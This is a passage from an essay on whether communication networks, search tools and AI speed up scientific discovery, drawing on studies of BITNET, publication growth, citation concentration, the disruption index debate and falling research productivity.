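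The war also comes close to testing one part of the growth equation, because it left isolated scientists with less of the world's knowledge to use without making their problems any easier. Their loss of output is good evidence that existing knowledge speeds up discovery, so the exponent a is above zero, but it doesn't measure b, the drag from harder problems.

### Email between universities

BITNET was a computer network that let academics exchange email and files. City University of New York and Yale joined first, in May 1981, and by 1990 it connected 225 institutions. Unlike British towns in 1840, universities chose when to join, so researchers have to consider whether a university joined because its staff were already collaborating more.

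*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied papers from 270 American universities in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. It compared pairs of universities before and after both had joined Bitnet, an early computer network, and found that collaboration increased by about 40 per cent. The percentage is large partly because any given pair rarely worked together. The increase amounts to about seven more collaborating pairs a year in every 10,000.

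Two of Agrawal and Goldfarb's checks suggest that the network was responsible. Collaboration didn't rise when only one university in a pair had joined, though it should have if ambitious universities were both joining and collaborating more. It also didn't rise in the years before both had joined, and the largest increases came two and three years afterwards. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they can't rule out other explanations completely, because they had no measure that predicted which universities would join early, whereas Dittmar could use a city's distance from Mainz to predict early adoption of printing.

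The largest increase, 133 per cent, was between top-ranked and middle-ranked universities. Among these pairs, the effect was strongest for universities less than 100 kilometres apart, such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Northeastern University, both in the Boston area. This is surprising, because email saves the most trouble when people are far apart. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that people come up with joint projects when they meet and use email to carry them out. A department with expensive lasers could run an experiment and send the data to a neighbour with the time and skill to analyse it. In a sample of 163 collaborations, many involved people who had once been at the same university, most often as professor and student.

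These findings don't show that engineers produced more research in total. The seven journals published 1,989 papers in 1981 and 1,401 in 1991, with ups and downs in between. Because the journals had limited space, extra papers from middle-ranked universities may have displaced other people's. Agrawal and Goldfarb say they can't tell from their data whether BITNET made research more productive overall.

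Ding, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, followed individual scientists instead. They studied 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions from 1969 to 1993, according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis (2011). Scientists became more productive and worked with more people when BITNET was available on their campus. This is closer to evidence of a gain in total output, but one scientist's extra papers may still take journal space that would have gone to another's.

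Patents avoid this problem because patent offices don't have a fixed number to grant. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with ties to a university patented substantially more after the university joined BITNET. The increase came from people who had not invented together before, and from patents closely related to science. Patenting by corporate inventors without university ties did not change, so a general rise in patenting can't explain the result. This is the best evidence that BITNET led to more inventions as well as more joint papers, although some of the extra patents may be for ideas that people would previously have published or kept to themselves.

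NSFNET, a later forerunner of the internet set up by the National Science Foundation in 1985, had somewhat different effects. Goldstein's *Communication costs in science* (2024) examined 20 disciplines at leading American research universities between 1981 and 1999, and found that joining NSFNET raised citations per paper by roughly 10 per cent. Citations within each field increased while those between fields decreased, and universities that joined did not collaborate noticeably more. More citations per paper could mean better papers, or only that people found it easier to look up work they already knew about.

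### Who gains from a cheaper channel

The war reduced the output of the best scientists most. Those with above-average records lost between 5 and 15 times as many papers as the rest, partly because they had been publishing more. BITNET, by contrast, mainly helped middle-ranked universities. These findings are compatible if a channel helps people who can use the information it carries and couldn't easily get it before. In 1914 the most productive scientists made the most use of foreign research. By the 1980s, engineers at top universities may already have had plenty of contact with one another, while capable engineers at less prominent universities had less.

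Agrawal and Goldfarb found no clear increase in collaboration for the lowest-ranked third of universities, whichever partners they had. The gains from NSFNET also went mostly to middle- and top-ranked institutions. Cheaper communication brought more people into research, but it seems to have helped only those who already had some of the training and equipment they needed.

### One-time gains and continuing loops

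Suppose a new channel permanently makes researchers 10 per cent faster at any given level of knowledge. With a feedback exponent e of 0.5, knowledge that would have grown by 2 per cent in the first year grows by 2.2 per cent instead. After a century it is growing by about 1.05 per cent a year rather than 1 per cent, and the stock of knowledge is about 10 per cent larger than it would have been. Knowledge stays ahead of where it would have been, but its growth still slows, as it does after any invention that raises only the constant c.

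A new communication channel contributes to a continuing loop if the faster research it allows brings the next channel sooner. Suppose the next channel would take 50 years to invent at the old pace, and each new channel makes researchers 10 per cent faster. The next three channels then take 45, 41 and 38 years. But if each channel also takes 10 per cent more work to invent than the last, the interval stays at about 45 years. If it takes 20 per cent more work, the intervals get longer, even though every channel helps to produce the next.

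The studies of letters and networks can roughly estimate the 10 per cent in this example, but not the intervals or the growing amount of work. Steinwender's data cover only two years, and the data on the Penny Post end in 1849, long before anyone could telegraph across the Atlantic.

Cheaper post may have helped physicists work out the science that later telegraph engineers needed. About a fifth of the articles in the *Philosophical Transactions* during this period were on electricity or magnetism, and more than 4,900 letters to and from Michael Faraday, who worked on both, survive. But engineers had working telegraphs by 1844, only four years after the postal reform, so the Penny Post can't have done much to help create the first ones. Hanlon and colleagues didn't test whether it helped with later ones.

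Even with a longer run of data, a comparison between towns would probably miss such an effect. If cheaper letters helped someone in Manchester improve the telegraph, people in Norwich could use the improvement too. Suppose the Penny Post raised invention by 10 per cent in one town and 5 per cent in another, and a better telegraph later raised it by 20 per cent in both. The first town would still be ahead by the same proportion, so the comparison would not show the telegraph's effect. Comparing places removes whatever they all share, which is why these studies are convincing about the immediate effects of cheaper communication. But the main product of a feedback loop is better tools that everyone can use, so comparing places also removes most of the evidence for a loop.

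The price cuts and time savings suggest one form of damping. The Atlantic cable reduced a delay of about ten days to one, so no later channel could save more than a day on the same message. The Penny Post cut the price of a three-sheet letter from London to Edinburgh by 95 per cent, leaving only 2 pence to save. Later networks could match these gains only by doing things that earlier ones could not, as BITNET did by letting engineers send one another data files.

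Cheaper post also added to the reading load that worried Heylighen. The Post Office carried about 4 letters per person in England and Wales in 1839 and about 17 in 1849.

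## Evidence from publication records: more papers, limited attention

A person who gets 17 letters a year instead of 4 can still read them all, but scientists have long had more papers than they can read. The scientific literature grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018, while the time each person has for reading stayed about the same. If researchers miss more useful work as the literature grows, the papers they publish help to damp the gains.

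### Price's forecast

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, made this growth famous. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he estimated that science had been doubling every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries. He argued that this had to stop, because two more tenfold increases would mean more scientists than people. He expected an S-shaped curve, in which growth is nearly exponential at first and then levels off, and he thought the slowdown might already have begun.

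In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four publication databases to measure growth in the cumulative number of published works up to 2018. This total grew by 2.87 per cent a year until the early nineteenth century, 5.62 per cent during the Industrial Revolution and 3.78 per cent from 1881 to 1952. Since then it has grown by 5.08 per cent a year, which doubles it every 14 years.

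They also tested Price's S-curve. A single exponential fitted better for all publications together. The S-curve did slightly better for the physical and technical sciences, but a series of exponentials with different rates fitted far better than either. The supply of scientists must eventually limit growth, as Price argued, but the number of papers had not levelled off by 2018.

The scientific literature grew mainly because there were more scientists, so its growth doesn't prove that better tools made scientists faster. Bornmann and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, who followed more than 40,000 scientists through their first fifteen years of publishing. After adjusting for the growing number of co-authors, they found that the publication rate per scientist had not risen in a century.

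### What one reader can cover

Carol Tenopir, an information scientist, has surveyed American academics about their reading. They reported reading about 27 articles a month in 2005 and about 22 in 2012. At the 2012 rate, an academic reads 264 articles a year, which is 26 per cent of the output of a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year. If that output grows by 5.08 per cent a year and the academic keeps reading at the same rate, the share falls to 13 per cent after 14 years. By the end of a 40-year career, the field publishes about 7,260 papers a year, and the academic reads less than 4 per cent of them.

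In practice scientists specialise. If the field splits in two every 14 years, a reader who stays with one half each time always covers 26 per cent of their field, but that field gets narrower. The reader may then miss useful results in a neighbouring specialty.

How much of the literature researchers read matters less if they can find the best papers. Scientists cut off by the First World War suffered most from losing the top 1 per cent of foreign research. In a field with 10,000 papers a year, the top 1 per cent is 100 papers, which one person can read. In a field with 100,000, it is 1,000, nearly four times what the academics Tenopir studied read, so one person could not read them all even with a perfect search tool.

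### Tools against overload

People were building tools to cope with information overload long before scientific journals existed. Ann Blair, a historian at Harvard, describes many of them in *Too Much to Know* (2010). Medieval friars compiled alphabetical concordances to the Bible. After printing arrived, the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner complained of a harmful abundance of books, and in 1545 he published a catalogue of about 10,000 works. He also explained how to make an index by copying entries onto slips of paper and sorting them. Other compilers sold excerpts arranged by topic, so that readers didn't have to read the originals. These collections soon became enormous. One that Theodor Zwinger began in 1565 had reached about ten million words by 1631, and its index filled a separate volume.

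Price also noticed that journals of abstracts, which only summarised other journals, appeared around 1830, when there were about 300 scientific journals. By 1950 there were about 300 journals of abstracts.

An abstract a twentieth as long as its paper lets people survey twenty times as many papers in the same time. The literature grows by 5.08 per cent a year, so it becomes twenty times as large in about 60 years. By then, people reading abstracts can survey only the same share of it as they could at the start by reading full papers. In the growth equation, abstracts raise the constant c but do not change the exponent e.

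Searching by Ashby's method of repeated halving takes only one more step when the literature doubles in size, provided that someone has sorted the papers suitably. Eugene Garfield's Science Citation Index, launched in the 1960s, let readers look up a known paper and find later ones that cited it, without the cumbersome subject headings that Bush had complained about in 1945. Search engines such as Google Scholar now do this in seconds and also use citations to rank their results.

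However, a new paper has no citations yet, so a good one may stay near the bottom of the list only because nobody has found it.

### Does searching narrow what people cite?

In 2008 the sociologist James Evans reported in *Science* that online access seemed to narrow research. He studied 34 million articles and found that as more back issues of journals went online, authors cited newer work and concentrated their citations on fewer articles. He suggested that people leafing through printed volumes came across older and less obvious papers, while people who searched online quickly found the prevailing opinion and followed it.

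Other researchers found the opposite trend in science as a whole. Larivière, Yves Gingras and Éric Archambault reported in 2009 that, over the twentieth century, citations had become more widely spread among papers and fewer papers had gone uncited. A team at Google Scholar found in 2014 that 36 per cent of citations went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28 per cent in 1990. Evans estimated the effect of online access, while the others measured the overall trend, so both could be right if something else broadened citation by more than online access narrowed it.

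AI search tools may broaden reading. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used the release of Bing's chatbot in February 2023 as a natural experiment. They examined 246 million visits to a large archive of preprints, which are papers posted before journals accept them. Compared with visitors from Google, those from Bing began to open books 26 per cent more often, and to open slightly newer papers with fewer citations. The chatbot may also have attracted different people to Bing, which would affect the comparison. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that AI will send everyone to the same famous papers.

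### Large fields and their classics

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that too many papers can slow a field down even when the papers are searchable. When readers have no time to judge each new idea on its merits, they place it by the well-known papers it cites. Authors therefore cite the classics and avoid ideas that are hard to relate to them. New ideas also compete for attention, so none gets enough to spread through the field.

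Chu and Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, their share was 16.7 per cent, while the share going to the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7 per cent to a little over 20 per cent.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
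|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1 per cent | 9 years | less than 1 year |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | 49 per cent | 13 per cent |

The times in the table are for papers published in 1980. In a small field, successful papers climbed slowly as people came across them in other papers' references. In a large field, a paper was less likely to ever become a classic, and the few that did got there almost at once.

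Some of this pattern may come from the size of the citation counts. In a small field, a few citations may separate the tenth most-cited paper from the fortieth, so chance alone can reshuffle the top 50 every year. In a large field the gaps are wider, so the order is more stable regardless of how readers judge the papers.

Fields also tend to grow as they age, and an old field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. Chu and Evans found that field size still mattered after they adjusted for the passage of time, and that established scientists cited the classics more as their field grew, so the change wasn't just due to newcomers with different habits. They acknowledge they can't rule out other causes.

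Chu and Evans's results needn't conflict with Larivière's. He counted citations to papers in their first few years, while they counted citations to papers of any age. Citations to recent papers could become more evenly spread while the most-cited older papers kept their rank.

### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

The bottom row of the table uses a measure called the CD index, which depends on whether later authors still cite a paper's sources. Let F be the number of later papers that cite only the paper itself, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

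CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If F is 10, B is 4 and R is 6, the index is 0.3. It ranges from 1, when everyone who cites the paper does so without citing its sources, to −1, when everyone who cites the paper also cites its sources. The index is based on the assumption that a disruptive paper makes its sources obsolete.

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in a 2023 article in *Nature*, using citations from the five years after publication. The average index value fell between 1945 and 2010 from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year, so their share of the growing literature shrank.

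Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that most of the decline came from bad records. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Suppose the true average is always 0, but 10 per cent of old papers have lost their references, compared with 2 per cent of new ones. The measured average would fall from 0.1 to 0.02 even though science hadn't changed.

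About 970,000 of the papers in the original data had a score of 1. A fault in the plotting software had left them out of the charts of the spread of scores, but the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They also looked up 100 papers and 100 patents that supposedly had no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents had some.

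Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the 100 papers came from SciSciNet, which had three times as many entries without references as Web of Science, the database they had used. SciSciNet included editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and several *Captain Underpants* books. Of the 100 papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The other three were not in the original study.

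Park and colleagues then ran their critics' regression on the original data, adjusting for papers without references. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They compare this to the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and one that won a Nobel Prize, at 0.131. But 0.082 is far smaller than the falls they reported in 2023. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the regression adjusts for other changes too, but much of the original drop seems to have come from something other than a loss of disruptive ideas.

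*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had chosen a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption* (Vrije Universiteit Brussel, 2026). They had also tried to reconstruct the original Web of Science analysis, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, though Funk said they had done it improperly.

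Another objection would hold even if the records were perfect. Authors now publish more papers and cite more references in each, so more later papers are likely to cite at least one of a paper's sources. In the example above, if R rises from 6 to 26, the index falls from 0.3 to 0.15, although the paper is no less original. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), among others, make this criticism, and The Economist reports that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015 in their reanalysis. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) defends the index, arguing that the fame of a paper's most-cited reference matters, not the number of references. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects the index altogether, arguing that people cite for many social reasons.

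Park and colleagues point to nearly 100 studies that find a decline, including some that analyze the wording of papers instead of citations. They also cite studies in which disruptiveness rose in young fields such as AI, which is hard to explain if the decline is purely mechanical. Some decline is therefore likely, but its estimated size depends heavily on how researchers measure it. The dispute also weakens Chu and Evans's evidence on disruption, because large fields produce more papers that can cite a given reference. Chu and Evans's findings about the most-cited lists don't depend on the disruption index.

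### Does knowledge grow as fast as the literature?

The number of papers is a poor measure of how much people know. In *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to measure knowledge itself, using 213 million publications and 7.6 million patents. They found that knowledge grew by roughly the same amount every year while the number of publications grew exponentially. About 9 per cent of publications accounted for 91 per cent of the knowledge.

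The knowledge quantification index treats each paper as a belief and each citation as an inheritance from an earlier belief. It calculates how much uncertainty the pattern of citations removes, compared with the same papers without that pattern. The calculation doesn't use the papers' content, so a false result can raise the index if many people cite it, and a result that nobody cites adds almost nothing even if it is true.

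The scale is also a problem. The index is the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits. Bits are a logarithmic scale, like the chess ratings that Felten used, and exponential growth looks like a straight line on such a scale. This makes the index's linear growth much less surprising, though it doesn't prove that the growth had to be linear, because the index also depends on how the papers are connected.

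If knowledge really grew linearly while the number of scientists grew exponentially, the damping would be extreme. The exponent in Jones's model would have to keep falling.

Kang and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't use citations. They listed 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long mathematicians took to prove them. But the list leaves out every conjecture that is still open, and it mixes Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 357 years, with problems that took two or three. Mathematicians may also have chosen harder problems as their methods improved.

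### Throwing data away

Scientific instruments produce far more data than the literature does, and physicists have dealt with the overload by discarding nearly all of the data. In ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second. Each recorded crossing takes up roughly 1.5 megabytes, so keeping them all would require storing 60 terabytes a second. During the run from 2015 to 2018, fast electronics selected about 100,000 crossings a second and software reduced these to about 1,000, so the system permanently discarded all but one crossing in 40,000.

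This kind of selection can work extremely well. Only about one collision in a billion produces a Higgs boson, yet physicists found the particle in 2012 with an earlier version of the same system. They could write rules for what to keep because theory predicted what the particle's remains would look like. Such rules may discard something nobody predicted, which is partly why physicists also keep a small random sample of crossings.

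Large volumes of data therefore need not damp the gains where people can say in advance what they want. Journal editors can't write a comparable rule for important new ideas, so they and their reviewers have to read the papers, and AI is now adding to the number they receive.

### AI and the supply of papers

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints posted between 2018 and June 2024. After authors began using AI, their output rose by 36 to 60 per cent, depending on the archive, compared with similar authors who had not used it. The gains were largest, reaching 89 per cent in biology, among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, for whom writing in English probably took more effort.

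Kusumegi and colleagues count an author as an AI user once he or she posts a paper that shows signs of AI. People are more likely to post one during a productive period, which could exaggerate the effect, and the researchers say they haven't shown that AI caused the increase. But if every author's output rose by 36 per cent, the increase would equal about six years of normal growth in the literature.

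The extra papers may also be harder to review. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for papers written with it. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2024. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of careful work, and reviewers who can't rely on it have to spend longer on the substance.

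Those 7,243 submissions required about 28,000 reviews, or nearly four each. Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The field was growing quickly anyway, so AI writing tools can't account for all of that increase. But the extra reviewing takes researchers' time whatever the cause.

The use of AI in the research itself has a longer record. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. Prolific scientists have more chances to write at least one paper with AI, which would produce a gap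 even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they don't claim to have fully identified the cause.

Hao and colleagues then measured the range of topics the papers covered, using a language model to compare texts much as Koschnick did. Batches of AI papers covered a range 4.63 per cent narrower than batches of other papers, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. AI papers clustered on topics with plentiful data, and Hao and colleagues worry that researchers will neglect questions with little data.

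The narrowing is small and applies to AI papers as a group. These make up 0.75 per cent of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by much yet. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds that papers using AI score higher for both novelty and citations, especially when researchers adapt AI to their field. Papers can combine ideas in unusual ways and still concentrate on the same few subjects.

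Whether the feedback loop amplifies intelligence depends less on the number of papers than on whether AI improves selection as quickly as it increases output. The Bing results suggest that AI can help readers find relevant work. Its effect on reviewing is less certain. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that AI could check methods and claims for reviewers, but they warn that editors short of time may judge papers by the author's reputation and university. That would hurt the newcomers whom AI had helped to write.

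## Evidence from research productivity: what each advance costs

Economists can measure progress more directly than by counting papers. They take a measure such as the number of transistors on a chip or the corn grown on an acre of land, and work out how much research each improvement takes. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that each improvement takes far more research than it used to in almost every area they studied.

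They calculate research productivity by dividing the yearly percentage growth in whatever is improving by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers raise crop yields by 2 per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 4,000 to do the same, research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a degree. Money that a laboratory spends on computers therefore counts as if it had been spent on hiring researchers, and a less able recruit on a low salary counts as less than one researcher.

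### Chips, crops, medicine and the American economy

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend called Moore's law. By 2014, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain that they added up research by 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment. Narrower and broader counts gave increases of 8 to 26 times. Intel's figures alone would have given a 347-fold increase, because Intel was a young company in 1971 and did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research.

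American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yield growth did not speed up, so the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. The fall was 12-fold if research on herbicides and pesticides is also counted. But on this broader count, research productivity for cotton rose slightly.

For cancer, Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by the number of publications about clinical trials. The years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than 8 per publication in 1985 to just over one in 2006. This evidence is weaker because the number of publications can grow faster than the amount of research. When they counted all cancer publications instead of only those about trials, research productivity fell by a factor of just 1.2 between 1975 and 2006. Research productivity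 had also risen until the mid-1980s, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

Bloom and colleagues also looked at productivity across the whole American economy, because new industries might keep it growing even if progress slowed within every industry. They used total factor productivity, the output that the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and the growth of total factor productivity fell by nearly half, so research productivity fell 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund, who used the same method on firms in Germany and China and found declines there too.

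### The measured feedback exponent

Bloom and colleagues write the growth rate of knowledge as

(dA/dt) / A = α·A<sup>−β</sup>·S

where S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research productivity falls as knowledge accumulates. Multiplying both sides by A gives dA/dt = α·S·A<sup>1−β</sup>. With S fixed, this is the growth equation from the theory section, and the feedback exponent e is 1 − β.

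To find β, they divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which A grows. For the American economy, these are about 5.1 per cent and 1.5 per cent a year, so β is 3.4 and e is −2.4. Charles Jones, one of the four authors, later put β at about 3 in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), which makes e about −2.

| What improved | Research effort | Research productivity | Exponent e |
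|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 times | fell 41-fold | −2.4 |
| Transistor density, 1971–2014 | 18 times | fell 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 5 to 23 times | fell 12- to 52-fold | −3.5 to −6.2 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 2 to 6 times | fell 4- to 12-fold | −2.7 to −5.8 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 2 to 11 times | from a slight rise to a 4-fold fall | 1.9 to −1.5 |

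An exponent of −2 means that when knowledge doubles, each researcher adds only a quarter as much to it per year as before. If knowledge starts by growing at 2 per cent a year and the number of researchers never changes, knowledge takes 117 years to double and another 933 to double again. With an exponent of 0.5, the same doublings take 41 and 59 years. The American economy kept growing because research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year. Dividing that rate by 3, which is 1 minus the exponent of −2, gives steady growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, close to the actual rate.

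The loop is therefore damped, but information tools may still have helped. The measurements include whatever help researchers in the 1990s got from computers and networks. The exponent e is a − b, where a is the effect of better tools and b is the drag from harder problems, so an exponent of −2 could mean that a is 0 and b is 2, or that a is 1 and b is 3. In the second case, the tools would be speeding researchers up in proportion to everything people know, and research productivity would have fallen much faster without them. Nobody has measured a and b separately for the whole economy.

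The exponent for chips is much higher. Transistor density rose by a factor of about three million between 1971 and 2014, while the research effort needed for each doubling rose only by a factor of 18. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because companies hired so many researchers and progress was so fast. The loop may therefore be strongest in information technology, though even there the exponent is below 1.

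Comparing chips with the whole economy needs care, because doubling transistor density is worth much less than doubling everything the economy produces. The exponent also depends on the scale used to measure knowledge. If true knowledge were the fourth power of total factor productivity, an exponent of −2 would become 0.25, but no such change of scale could raise it to 1. The evidence for damping (an exponent below 1) is therefore much stronger than the evidence that old knowledge makes new knowledge harder to find (an exponent below 0).

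Some economists doubt that constant percentage growth is the right standard, for example in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* column. Bloom and colleagues conceded that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The standard is reasonable for the loop claim, because a loop that could sustain exponential growth by itself would not need ever more researchers.

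Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the discoveries. If discoveries rise only with the three-quarters power of research effort, β falls from 3 to 2.25 and e rises from −2 to −1.25.

### The burden of knowledge

Benjamin Jones, another economist, proposed that research gets harder because, as knowledge accumulates, people must learn more before they can add to it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he argued that innovators respond by studying for longer and specialising more narrowly, so each can do less alone and has to work in a team.

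American patent records fit this account. Jones found that inventors' average age at first patent was rising by about 0.6 years a decade, and the number of inventors per patent by about 17 per cent. Inventors were also becoming less likely to switch fields between patents. In fields with a larger body of earlier knowledge, inventors specialised more and worked in larger teams, but they didn't first patent noticeably later.

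These trends are too small to explain the whole decline. Over four decades, a rise of 0.6 years a decade shortens a working life of perhaps 35 years by 2.4 years, or about 7 per cent. Teams that grow by 17 per cent a decade become 1.9 times as large. If a patent takes each team member as long as before, the two trends together would cut patents per inventor's career by about half, whereas research productivity in the American economy fell 8-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Larger teams might also produce better inventions, or teams might have grown because email has made collaboration easier.

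Information tools could reduce the burden if they helped people learn faster or use results without learning to derive them. A biologist can run a statistical program without being able to write one. But the trial with Turkish pupils suggests that people may end up knowing less when a tool does the work for them, and someone who wants to extend a result usually has to understand it.

### New drugs per dollar

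Drug research is a good test of the loop because its tools improved enormously. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and chemists learned to make and test vast numbers of compounds by machine.

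Scannell and colleagues suggested several causes, and only some of them involve harder science. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, which get cheaper when their patents expire. They compared this to a pop industry in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles, whose whole catalogue was free. Regulators had also become more cautious after each scandal. Companies may have relied too much on screening large numbers of molecules against a single target, although results in a dish often fail to predict results in patients. Faster screening doesn't shorten clinical trials, so Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up drug development.

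The decline stopped at about the time they were writing. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, drug-research productivity more than doubled between 2007 and 2014, from an eleventh of its 1970 level to a fifth. In 2020 Scannell and several co-authors confirmed that the decline had ended around 2010. They credited better information about the causes of disease, including genetic evidence, along with more work on rare diseases and regulators who were more willing to approve drugs for them.

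American regulators approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, roughly twice as many as in a typical year of the late 2000s. Spending has also grown, and a drug for a rare disease helps fewer people, so productivity is still far below its 1950s level. But the rise in approvals suggests that a better tool can eventually increase output when it helps researchers choose the right target, as we would expect from Ashby's view of intelligence as selection.

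### Are the measurements wrong?

Official statistics would have to leave out a lot of growth for e to be 0 or higher. Research effort grows by 4.3 per cent a year, so knowledge would have to grow at the same rate for e to be 0, and by 8.6 per cent a year for e to be 0.5. Measured growth is about 1.5 per cent. The statistics may leave out improvements in quality and many of the benefits of new products, particularly free ones such as search engines. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated in 2019 that American statistics had left out about half a percentage point of growth a year because of the way they handle products that replace older ones. Adding this would raise e from about −2 to a little below −1.

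New subjects replace old ones. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (*The Life Cycle of Ideas*, 2026) sorted 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics and found that individual topics tended to rise and then decline while the field as a whole kept growing. This fits Kurzweil's view that a new method takes over when an old one runs out. But the size of a field doesn't measure how productive its researchers are, and the figures for the American economy already include the new industries.

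A more serious challenge is that research may still be producing ideas as efficiently as ever, with something else holding back growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to almost all American firms with employees, using confidential census records. Real research spending had tripled since 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, as Bloom and colleagues would expect. But patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. A firm that increased its research spending by 10 per cent got about 2.5 per cent more patents at the start of the period, and 4.7 per cent more by the end.

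Firms may simply have become more eager to patent. Fort and colleagues therefore checked patents that other firms cited, and patents whose wording was new at the time and widely copied later. Both showed similar increases per research dollar. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker also did not weaken. But many ideas never become patents, and if those have become harder to find, this study would not show it.

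Fort and colleagues found that, after accounting for each firm's own patents, the growth that firms had in common declined. They suggest this may be partly because firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas. If so, the result counts against the loop claim, because a feedback loop depends on people building on one another's discoveries. Regulation and changes in competition are also possible causes, and an essay in Asterisk makes the related suggestion that ideas are getting harder to sell.

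In another study of census data, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) found that the return on an extra dollar of research in American manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. But competitors' research had become more effective too, so each firm's results went out of date sooner. A firm may therefore spend heavily just to keep up with its rivals.

Bloom and colleagues may also count some research effort that was unlikely to produce much. Fort and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, who found that average productivity falls temporarily when more people move into research, because the newcomers are less suited to it. Adjusting for salaries removes some of this effect, but only if pay reflects ability. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that established companies may also do research mainly to protect their position.

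### Do the gains arrive late?

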